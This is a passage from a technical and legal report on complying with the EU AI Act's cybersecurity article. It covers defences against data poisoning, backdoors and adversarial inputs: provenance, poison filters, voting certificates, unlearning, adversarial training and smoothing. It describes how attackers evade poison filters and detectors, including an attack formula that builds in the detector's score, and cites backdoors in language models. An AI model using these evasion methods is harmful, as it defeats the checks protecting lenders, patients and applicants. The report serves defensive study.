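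Article 10 sets quality criteria for training, validation and test data, including that the data should be as free of errors as possible. This overlaps with the duty to resist poisoning in Article 15, but providers cannot rely on data quality checks alone, because a check for errors may miss a clean-label attack.

Article 13 requires instructions for deployers, which, according to Nolte and colleagues, must describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect cybersecurity. The maker of an AI system that reads X-rays could warn hospitals that it tested the system only on images sent directly from a scanner. A hospital that accepts scans from elsewhere would then know it needs its own checks.

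### Logs, incidents and retraining

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. These logs could show that one person submitted 40 nearly identical loan applications in a day. The provider also needs a history of changes to its training data, because the logs would not necessarily show who changed a label before training.

Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after release, following a plan that is part of the technical documentation. The 2026 amendment gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on these plans, including a template. That is three months before the rules start to apply to Annex III uses.

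Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. An attack that fails or causes little harm may not qualify, so the reports will undercount attacks. Some reports will go to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority, mainly when the same company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the amendment lists exceptions, including critical infrastructure and certain systems provided by financial institutions.

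Retraining may require a new conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* page states that a new assessment is necessary after a "substantial modification". Its *Recital 128* page explains that a system counts as new after a change that may affect its compliance. Changes to a system that continues to learn are exempt if the provider planned them in advance and described them in its documentation.

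A lender could plan monthly retraining in this way, but it could not have planned the effect of a poisoned batch of records on the model. If an attack changed the system's performance beyond the documented limits, the exception would probably not apply. Repairing the model could also count as a substantial modification if the repair involved a new architecture or much less data. A provider can reduce this uncertainty by including in its original documentation a procedure for removing poisoned records and retraining.

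### Conformity assessment and the Cyber Resilience Act

Providers of most Annex III systems, including those for credit and recruitment, carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or, where available, the Commission's common specifications. The draft cybersecurity standard listed in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) could eventually serve as one of these harmonised standards. For products under Annex I, the procedure depends on the product's own safety law.

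Some providers can demonstrate cybersecurity through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general security law for products with digital elements. Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024) reproduces the conditions: the product must meet that law's security requirements, the manufacturer's processes must meet its rules on handling vulnerabilities, and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The European Commission's *Article 42* page shows that the 2026 amendment added this route to the AI Act itself.

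The condition on the declaration limits how much work this route saves. A printed pattern could still fool the face recognition model in a smart camera that has encrypted connections and regular updates. The European Commission's *Recital 77* page explains that the security risk assessment should cover data poisoning and adversarial attacks. The main benefit is that the provider can usually cover both laws in one assessment. In *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, an AI Office presentation, Jugel (2025) describes the AI Act's procedure as the default. Certain products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as important or critical must instead follow that act's procedures for their cybersecurity.

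This route does not cover accuracy or robustness, so the provider must still show that the system withstands accidental faults. A camera maker could satisfy Article 15(5) and still fail Article 15(4) if its model stops working in poor light.

A certificate under the EU's Cybersecurity Act also creates a presumption that a system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but only those the certificate covers. A certificate for secure data storage, for example, would not cover false records or altered inputs. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Cybersecurity Act's definition of cybersecurity includes accidental threats, while Article 15(5) covers only deliberate ones.

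### Dates, guidance and fines

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 delayed the application of Article 15 but left its wording unchanged. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, days before most high-risk duties were due to begin, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The reasons given in the Official Journal of the European Union include late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements.

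Modulos, which sells AI governance software, reports that systems on the market before these dates are exempt from Article 15 until their design changes significantly. Those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A lender could therefore keep using a 2027 scoring model without meeting Article 15, but might lose the exemption by redesigning the model to resist attacks.

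Article 15 may also apply only in part to some products. The amendment, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where product safety laws already give equal or better protection, so that it can limit the AI Act's requirements. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which fall under a separate part of Annex I.

The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 15. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026, more than three months late (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). They cover only which systems are high-risk, and guidance on compliance was still to follow (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that the guidelines are not binding. They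 do not settle any of the disputed terms in Article 15(5).

Breaching Article 15 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* page. The higher figure is the limit for large companies, so a provider with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. A successful attack does not in itself prove a breach, because Article 15 requires appropriate, not perfect, protection. A provider with inadequate protection can be in breach even if nobody has attacked its system.

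## Protecting training data and pre-trained models

Article 15(5) requires measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks. Keeping poisoned data out is often more effective than detecting it later, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies from seven other countries. But every preventive measure misses some attacks, so a provider also needs the other kinds of measures.

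### Keeping poisoned data out

A provider can avoid some poisoned data by choosing its sources carefully. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, advises organisations to use authoritative sources where possible and to record where their data came from. It also advises them to keep this record in a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not change old ones.

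A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one label in the file changes the code. A digital signature ties the hash to a person or company, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it. A vendor of loan records can sign them, and the lender can check the signature when the records arrive. The NSA recommends that anyone who later edits the data sign the new version, and that organisations verify the database's certificate whenever they use the data for training. If the check fails, they should stop training and audit the database.

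But a hash does not show whether the data was falsified before it was hashed, and NCSC-NZ warns that such checks miss anything altered before publication. If a clerk takes a bribe to relabel defaulted loans as repaid and then signs the edits, the data will pass every later integrity check. The signature would still help an investigator by identifying the clerk and the edited records.

Hashes protect against attackers who buy expired domains, but not against poison in a fresh web crawl, because there is no earlier trusted copy to compare it with. For crawled data, the NSA suggests checking that sources agree, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This would stop an attacker who controls a few sites. It would probably be weaker against the automated comments that Graf and colleagues studied, because software can post the same text on thousands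 of sites.

A lender can also restrict who may edit labels and cap the number of records that each employee, labeller or supplier can contribute. The cap works only if the lender can tell contributors apart, since someone with 50 accounts can stay below the limit on each. Saving a dated copy of the dataset before every training run gives the lender a version to return to after an attack, though it does not prevent one.

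A provider that downloads a pre-trained model usually cannot inspect the data behind it. The NSA suggests asking the developer to certify that this data contained no known compromised material, but that certification would not cover poison the developer failed to notice. NCSC-NZ recommends file formats that store only a model's parameters, so that opening the file cannot run hidden code. It also recommends a register of model versions that the organisation has tested and approved. Checking a deployed model's hash against the register would detect neurons edited after approval, but not a backdoor already present at approval.

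### Checking records before training

An outlier filter removes records that lie far from the rest. It would probably catch the false records with a score of 0.0 that moved the lender's threshold, but an attacker could use less extreme scores and accept a smaller effect. A duplicate filter catches records or comments that an attacker adds many times, unless the attacker rewords each copy.

Label checks compare a label with independent evidence, such as a borrower's payments, or with the labels of similar records. The comparison with similar records can fail when an attack concentrates on one group. In Jagielski and colleagues' attack on census records, about half of a false record's closest neighbours could also be false. Neither check catches a clean-label attack, because the labels are correct.

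More elaborate filters look for signs of a shared pattern. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested one on datasets of images paired with text. The filter measures, among other things, whether similar images have unrelated captions, how often a phrase recurs, and whether deleting a phrase makes a caption more like those of similar images. It ranks every pair on several such measures and looks for those that rank high on more than one. It then determines how many pairs to remove, without needing the poisoned share of the data as an input. The table shows average results over 19 attacks.

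| Filter | What it examines | Poisoned pairs removed | Clean pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Match between image and text | 36.5% | 4.6% |
| VDC | A model's judgement of whether image and text agree | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| Detect-CLIP | How isolated a pair is from others | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| TraceGuard | Patterns across the whole dataset | 98.4% | 5.4% |

At TraceGuard's average rates, filtering a dataset of 100,000 pairs, 1,000 of them poisoned, would remove 984 poisoned pairs and about 5,300 clean ones. Roughly one in six removed pairs would be poisoned. The filter also removed 5–10% of the pairs in clean single-source datasets and 20% of those in a clean dataset with mixed sources. Removals are therefore weak evidence of an attack. If the filter mostly discards unusual but genuine records, it could also make a model less accurate for small groups of people.

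An attack can still succeed after a filter removes most of the poisoned data. In one case TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poisoned pairs, yet the attack succeeded 94.0% of the time after training, slightly more often than without the filter. In a separate test of the same attack, removing only the detected pairs left a success rate of 79.0%, while removing all the poisoned pairs cut it to 1.6%.

Li and colleagues also tested the filter against attackers who knew how it worked. For one backdoor, alternating between two phrasings of the target text cut the share of poisoned pairs detected to 12.7% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. For another, changing both the images and the text cut detection to 1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate without filtering from 87.4% to 8.1%.

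The most worrying result for providers is that, in tests on one backdoor, TraceGuard missed the poisoned pairs at all four shares of poisoned data tested below 5%. Many attacks, including Souly and colleagues' 250-document backdoor, use far less than that. The guardrail models in *Malice in Agentland* also missed most of the directly poisoned examples.

### Looking for poison with a trained model

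Some methods train a model on the suspect data and then examine how it responds. Activation clustering records the numbers a network computes internally for every example in a class, then groups the examples by those numbers. Poisoned examples may form their own group because the network classifies them by the trigger and the others by their ordinary content.

The spectral signatures method uses the same internal numbers. If hᵢ is the list of numbers for example i, h̄ is the average over the class, and v is the direction in which the examples vary most, each example's score is

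sᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²

The developer removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model. This works if the trigger causes more variation than anything else in the class. A few well-disguised examples may not cause that much variation, so this method may miss them.

Test conditions can make these methods look more effective than they are. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) applies both to spiking neural networks, which process timed pulses. In one test, 16.5% of the pool was poisoned (592 poisoned examples and 3,000 clean ones), compared with 10% in the attack itself. To calculate how many examples to remove, the researchers also used the true share of poison in the pool, which a real provider would not know. Even so, only one detection result was positive, and the researchers checked whether a difference in how they had prepared the data explained it.

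Influence estimates are used to find the training records behind a wrong decision. A simple version takes the gradient that a training record produces on the model's weights and the gradient that the wrong decision would produce if it were treated as correct, multiplies them weight by weight, and adds the results. In the earlier gradient-matching example, altering the borrower's record roughly doubled this score, from 0.02 to 0.04. But a genuine borrower with the same income and credit use who repaid would have the same score, so a high score can't prove that a record is false. The estimates are also inaccurate in large networks. Li, Li and colleagues found in *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* that even the most advanced ones did not reliably trace a poisoned result to the responsible data.

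A developer who suspects a backdoor can search for its trigger. For each possible answer t, the search looks for a small pattern δ that makes the model θ give that answer on many clean inputs x:

minimise the average of L(θ, x + δ, t) + λ · size(δ)

Here λ sets how strongly the search favours small patterns. If one answer needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, the model may have a backdoor that produces it. *Delta-Influence* (2024) notes that such searches use clean data, which a provider may not have for a downloaded model. The results are also harder to interpret when a model has only two answers, as in lending, because there are too few to compare. Language models have so many possible outputs that nobody can list every harmful one. A clean model can also respond to universal perturbations, so finding an effective pattern does not prove that someone planted it.

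Scanners for downloaded models mainly look for malicious code, and NCSC-NZ cites 2025 research in which harmful model files still got past the checks on popular sharing platforms.

Monitoring after release can catch poisoning that affects many decisions. The NSA suggests that a sudden, large change in performance is more likely to come from an attack, and a slow decline from gradual changes in the input data. This rule could mislead a provider, because a backdoor may cause no change until somebody uses the trigger, and an attacker can add false records slowly.

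### Limiting the damage from undetected poison

Robust statistics are methods whose results change little when some of the data is wrong. The lender whose threshold moved had used mean scores, which one extreme value can shift a long way. If it had used medians, the ten false records would have moved the median for repaid loans only five places down the list of genuine scores, however low the false scores were. In federated learning, taking the median of ten hospitals' updates at the central server would limit the effect of one enormous update.

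These methods need most of the relevant data to be uncorrupted. A median over 100,000 loans can tolerate a few hundred false records, but not 60 false records added to a group of 50 borrowers. Mathematicians have also proved guarantees for training models this way. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) points out that many of these guarantees concern average accuracy and assume that the test data resembles the clean training data. A guarantee about average accuracy does not protect any particular applicant.

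Levine and Feizi designed a defence that gives a guarantee for each decision. It uses a hash to assign every training record to one of k separate parts, trains one model on each part, and combines their predictions by vote. A poisoned record can affect only the model trained on its part.

Suppose a lender trains 251 models, and for one applicant 171 vote to refuse the loan and 80 vote to approve it. Adding or removing one training record changes one part, so it can switch at most one vote. Each switched vote narrows the gap by two. After 45 changes the worst possible result is 126 to 125, and the lender still refuses the loan. With 46 changes, an attacker might reverse the decision. In general, the number of changes that cannot alter a decision is

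r = (n₁ − n₂ − e) / 2, rounded down

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and e is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. For this applicant r is 45 in either case.

Replacing a record counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the new version may be assigned to a different part. The same vote therefore covers only 22 replaced records. A flipped label also counts as two changes, unless the lender assigns records to parts without using their labels.

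The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the whole system, because the proof does not depend on what the false records contain. It also applies to data that is already poisoned. If the lender's data differs from an honest dataset by at most 45 additions and removals, training on the honest data would have led to the same refusal. The guarantee covers only whether the decision would change, not whether refusing the loan was right.

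This makes it more useful to cap the number of records each supplier can add. With a cap of 40, no single supplier could have reversed this refusal by adding false records. An applicant with a vote of 130 to 121 has much less protection, since r is only 4. The lender could send such close decisions to a member of staff.

### What the guarantee depends on and what it costs

The proof fails if one record can influence several parts. The averages that Niewzwaag and colleagues used to fill gaps in their loan data would let one record do this, so a lender would have to prepare each part separately. Levine and Feizi had to fix a similar fault in image software they reused, which rescaled every part using figures calculated from the whole dataset. Training must also be repeatable, with a fixed order of records and fixed random choices. If all 251 models start from the same downloaded model, a backdoor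 in it could affect every vote, which the guarantee does not cover.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from only a small part of the data. The last column of the table shows how many images an attacker could add or remove with the system still guaranteed to classify at least half the test images correctly.

| Test | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
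|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

More parts allow a larger guarantee in principle, but on traffic signs and photographs they weakened the individual models so much that the guarantee shrank. The best CIFAR-10 result covers nine changes among 50,000 training images, while the gradient-matching attack altered 500 (1%). The defence's accuracy in that result was 70.2%, far below the 94.6% that a standard network reached in Fowl and colleagues' experiment.

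If the attacker can change only labels, each model can learn general features from all the images without labels, then use the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 parts, this version tolerated 392 flipped labels on CIFAR-10, and the models' vote was 89.0% accurate. A lender that verifies application data but worries that someone might edit the recorded outcomes might be able to use it.

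Simple models of tabular data may lose less accuracy than image networks. Niewzwaag and colleagues had about 317,000 training loans, so splitting them into 251 parts would leave about 1,260 in each. That is probably enough for a usable logistic regression with a few dozen weights, although each part would contain few defaults. Levine and Feizi tested only images, so a lender would have to measure the accuracy loss on its own model.

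Aggregation defenses add computation mainly in deployment, because every decision uses all the models. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) reduced this computation by making each network narrower. On 1.28 million small images, a single large network took 5.3 hours to train, while 16 narrower ones took 2.9 hours in total. The single network classified 50,000 images in 14.8 seconds. The 16 networks took 119.4 seconds, or 77.9 seconds when the computer processed the images in larger batches.

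Later variants give somewhat larger guarantees, for example by letting the parts overlap in a controlled way or by adding a second round of voting. There may be little room for dramatic improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient models comes within a constant factor of the best protection possible. This limit applies to general guarantees, so a defence against one specific attack could do better.

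### Containing an attack and retraining

Suppose a lender discovers in June that one account has been relabelling defaulted loans as repaid since March. It can block the account, quarantine every record the account touched, and go back to the last approved model from before March. If that model is too old to use, staff can decide applications by hand while the lender trains a new one.

The lender then needs to find the affected decisions. The dataset's history shows which model versions were trained on the false labels, and the system's logs show which applications those versions were used to decide. Scoring these applications again with a repaired model shows which decisions would change. A backdoor is harder to trace this way, because the lender must also work out which applications contained the trigger.

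Retraining without the false records is the standard remedy, although it may require a new conformity assessment. It only works if the provider finds enough of the poison. In the experiments in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, attackers manipulated 1% of the training data, and retraining failed to remove the harm even when developers left out 80% of the manipulated records. Part of the reason is that a backdoor needs a fixed number of examples. If an attacker plants 1,250 poisoned documents and the developer finds 80% of them, 250 remain, which is as many as Souly and colleagues needed to create a backdoor.

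It is therefore safer to drop every record from a suspect source than to drop only those that look false. Dated copies of the dataset make this easier, because the lender can restore a copy made before the source was compromised and add back only data from other sources. If the attack predates the oldest copy, the lender has no clean version to restore.

### Machine unlearning

Retraining a small credit model is cheap, but retraining a large network can cost too much to do often. Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen records from an existing model with much less computation. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image network and on GPT-2, a small language model. The tests favoured the methods by giving each one a complete list of the poisoned examples and allowing it up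 to 10% of the computation used in the original training.

No method consistently matched retraining. In one test, 1,250 poisoned images cut an image network's accuracy to 69.6%. Further training on the clean images raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% achieved by retraining. But the same method typically failed against targeted attacks such as gradient matching, even though the model's general accuracy looked good. Gradient ascent, which raises the model's loss on the poisoned examples, reduced targeted poisoning in the image network, but in the accuracy test it left the network at 10%, no better than guessing.

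Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they checked on simple linear models. Poisoned examples move a model's parameters further than ordinary examples do, so undoing the change takes more steps. They also move the parameters in directions that clean data hardly affects. The loan model with a trigger phrase is an extreme case of the second explanation, since training on clean records never changes the phrase's weight.

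The usual test of unlearning checks whether an outsider can tell that a record was in the training data. Most of the eight methods did well on that test but failed a more sensitive one, in which the researchers added random noise to some training examples and then looked for traces of the noise in the model. A provider that relied on the usual test could wrongly conclude that it had removed the poison.

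Later results are better for simple backdoors. *MUBox* (2025) reports that most of the unlearning methods it tested neutralised a backdoor when the developer had identified all the poisoned examples, though five did not. The backdoor's trigger was a visible pattern such as a small patch, which is probably easier to remove than the subtle changes made by gradient matching. Results for flipped labels were inconsistent.

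Other researchers have tried to work from an incomplete list of the manipulated data. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) adapted a method that weakens the parameters most closely tied to the known manipulated data, and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) states that existing methods rapidly get worse when the developer has found less than 80% of the manipulated data.

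Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, need no original training data at all. They put the suspected trigger into a small set of new images, give those images the attacker's label, and train the poisoned model on them briefly, which makes the backdoor stronger. They then move the parameters in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ − α(θ_worse − θ)

Here θ is the poisoned model, θ_worse is the model after the extra training, and α sets the size of the correction. If the weight on the loan model's trigger phrase is 2 and the extra training raises it to 3, an α of 2 brings it to 0. The correction also changes the other weights, so too large an α would make the model's ordinary decisions worse.

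Each model's score was its accuracy multiplied by the share of triggered images on which the attack failed. On two photo datasets, the method averaged 90.3, compared with 54.5 for Potion and 94.5 for a model trained only on clean data. It worked less well on random label errors, which have no common pattern to subtract. For networks trained from scratch, it recovered an average of 34.7% of the lost accuracy, and on a real dataset of mislabelled clothing pictures, ordinary fine-tuning on correctly labelled examples did better than the method.

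The method could help a provider that has learned the trigger from an incident and cannot retrain immediately. It is less useful against an unknown trigger or a targeted clean-label attack. According to *Position* (2026), unlearning methods still often fail to remove the effects of poisoning.

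## Protecting a deployed model against manipulated inputs

An attacker can alter the inputs to a deployed model even if its training data was clean. A provider can make the model harder to fool, and can also control which inputs reach it and how its output is used. Most research concerns the model, but lenders and hospitals can often gain more from controlling its inputs and outputs.

### Adversarial training

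Adversarial training means training a model on inputs that an attack has already altered. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

The maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. The minimisation is ordinary training on the altered input. If the worst loss within the budget were low enough for every input, no permitted attack could succeed. But PGD only estimates the worst loss, so a low loss under PGD is evidence of robustness, not proof.

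*Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives one training step as

θ ← θ − η · (1/N) · Σ ∇L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ*, yᵢ)

Here N is the number of examples in the step, δᵢ* is the change the attack found for example i, ∇L is the gradient with respect to the parameters, and η sets how far they move.

In the earlier three-field loan example, with weights of 2, −3 and 1, PGD changed the values in a future defaulter's application to (0.6, 0.3, 0.2), raising the score from −0.10 to 0.50. The model estimates a 0.62 probability of repayment for the altered application, so the gradient on the weights is 0.62 times the altered values, or about (0.37, 0.19, 0.12). Subtracting it (η = 1) gives weights of 1.63, −3.19 and 0.88, which lower the altered application's score to 0.19. This one step removes more than half of the attacker's margin but does not defeat the attack.

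An attacker can change a linear model's output more easily when its weights are large, so adversarial training favours smaller weights, and the model relies less on its inputs. This helps explain why making a model more robust can reduce its accuracy, since a field that an attacker can exploit may also contain useful information.

### Computing cost and shortcuts

Researchers commonly run ten steps of PGD on every training image. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), a training step then takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. The extra compute is needed mainly during training, because the finished model classifies inputs in the same way as any other model.

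Adversarial training with a single FGSM step takes less computation than with PGD but can fail badly. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained this way, with pixel changes of up to 12 on the 0–255 scale, classified 80.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly but none correctly under AutoAttack. A provider that checked only accuracy on unaltered images would miss this failure. Networks trained with two improved single-step methods kept 30% and 32% accuracy under the attack.

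Robust models also need to be larger. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks that learned to classify well with ordinary training could give the same answer to every input when trained against PGD. Their handwriting network's accuracy also dropped sharply when an attack slightly exceeded the budget used in training. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark of 16 models, nine kinds of attack and 20 attack strengths, in which robustness to the worst of these attacks was below random guessing.

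### Robust accuracy since 2017

After ordinary training, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of unaltered photographs correctly. Adversarial training lowered this to 87.3%, but the network still classified 45.8% correctly under attack by projected gradient descent (PGD), whereas strong attacks reduce the accuracy of undefended networks to zero.

The table shows the best model from selected years on the RobustBench leaderboard, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. Robust accuracy is the lowest figure that any recorded attack has produced.

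| Year | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Bartoldson and colleagues set the 2024 record for robust accuracy, 73.71%. It was still the leaderboard's best confirmed figure among the models Bunzel (2026) surveyed in July 2026 in *VanillaBench*. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), which is outside the leaderboard, reported a slightly higher 74.97%, with 95.76% accuracy on unaltered images.

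Models score lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the best model listed in *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, classifies 42.66% of images correctly under attack. The best ImageNet model listed there reaches 59.68%, but against attacks limited to half the perturbation size allowed on CIFAR.

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether more computation would close the gap. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million artificial images, fitted a formula to the results, and used it to predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they equate to some 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors. Their own record model needed more than 10²¹ operations. Scaling up existing training methods is therefore not practical, though better methods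 could lower the estimate.

Part of the remaining gap comes from the test itself. The researchers showed three members of their own team and GPT-4 the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the record model. These reviewers judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had hidden the original object or made the image look like something else. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.5%. The researchers estimated human accuracy on the full set at about 90%, assuming that people would correctly classify every image the model did. The sample of people was tiny, and the attacks were not designed to fool people.

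### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training can't rule out that a stronger, untried attack would succeed. Checking every permitted change to an input is impractical for a large network because, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains, the possible changes form a continuous set with very many dimensions. Randomised smoothing avoids this check by adding random noise to many copies of the input, classifying each copy and returning the most common answer.

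Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can then move the input without changing the answer. With two classes, the certified L2 radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each field and p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. It gives the number of standard deviations above the mean that has a share p of the distribution below it. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9,

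R = 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32

The proof considers the worst classifier with the same p, which has a straight boundary. If the attacker moves the input a distance d, at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) of the noisy copies still get the original answer. This minimum is 68% at d = 0.2 and 50% at d = 0.32, where the majority answer can change.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates it by sampling and uses a cautious lower limit. If 90 of 100 noisy copies get the same label, p is at least about 0.775 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius is only 0.19. If 90,000 of 100,000 do, the radius is again 0.32. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. Predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the system gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close.

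More noise gives a larger radius but hides more of the image. The table shows their ImageNet results.

| Certified radius | Noise (σ) | Accuracy without an attack | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Other methods give certificates without sampling. If a model's score can change by at most K for each unit of L2 distance, a score of z is safe within a radius of |z|/K. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built image networks with a tight limit of this kind and scaled them to between one and two billion parameters. For a logistic regression, the calculation is exact and requires no special training. In the loan example, K is 3.74, the L2 norm of the weights, so the applicant with a score of −0.10 has a radius of 0.027. A lender with such a model can compute the radius for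 every applicant and does not need smoothing.

### What a certified radius means

On a loan form with fields scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.32 covers a change of 0.32 in one field or 0.13 in each of six. It does not cover a change of 0.1 in each of the 28 fields, which is a distance of 0.53. It also does not cover switching a loan's purpose if the model stores each purpose as a separate 0-or-1 field, because that is a distance of 1.41. The noise could also hide the differences between good and bad borrowers, because with σ = 0.25 its standard deviation is a quarter of each field's range.

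On a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 values, the same radius allows every value to change by about 1.5 on the 0–255 scale. The standard RobustBench budget is 8, so an L2 certificate and a robust accuracy figure are hard to compare. A sticker, a rotation or a different camera angle will usually fall outside the radius. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies only the image part of a prompt and leaves general changes to the text for future work.

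A certified answer can also be wrong. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system can certify an input that an attacker has already altered. The certificate then guarantees that small further changes will not correct the mistake. The paper describes a useless classifier that gives the same answer to 75% of noisy copies of any input. With σ = 0.25, it would certify every loan application to a radius of 0.17. The paper also warns that certificates help attackers search for adversarial examples, so a provider should not publish them. It adds that the word "guaranteed" may persuade people to drop other safeguards.

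Certificates can understate robustness too. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested smoothed models with PGD attacks transferred from another model. Measured robustness was above the certified level in every case, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of the gap arises because the measured figure excluded inputs the model already misclassified, and because a transfer attack is weaker than the worst case a certificate covers.

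### Input cleaning and attack detectors

Input cleaning tries to remove an attacker's changes before the model sees them, for example by compressing an image or having a generative model redraw it. A detector instead flags inputs that look altered. Both are attractive because the provider can add them to an existing model without retraining it.

Many such defences failed because their designers had tested them only with attacks that ignored the defence. An attacker who knows about a detector can include it in the problem:

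maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ · D(x + δ) over all δ in S

D is the detector's suspicion score, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. To get past a cleaning step, the attacker computes the loss on the cleaned input. If the cleaning step has no useful gradient, the attacker can compute one from a smooth approximation of the step. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, a 2017 paper cited by Cohen and colleagues, reports attacks that bypassed ten detection methods.

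RobustBench shows a similar pattern for three components that researchers added to already robust models. Two filter the network's internal features, and the third is a block based on differential equations.

| Added component | Original model | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on the 2024 record model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Filter on a 2023 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
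| Equation block on a 2021 model | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each component seemed to help under AutoAttack. But when testers approximated the filters' gradients, or reused adversarial images made against the original model, all three versions did worse than the models without the components.

The leaderboard does not accept defences that block gradients, use randomness or solve an optimisation problem for each input. Croce and colleagues explain that, except for defences with proofs, these often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. Many cleaning methods have one of these features, so the ranking provides little information about them. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that its cleaning method beat the next best defence under AutoAttack by 1.67 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 1.84 on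 ImageNet. These gains are smaller than some of the drops in the table.

False alarms limit the usefulness of detectors even when attackers do not adapt. Suppose 10 of 10,000 loan applications are adversarial, and a detector catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Only nine of its roughly 109 alarms are correct. This error rate may be acceptable if an alarm leads to a quick document check, but not if it leads to an automatic refusal.

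### Controls around the model

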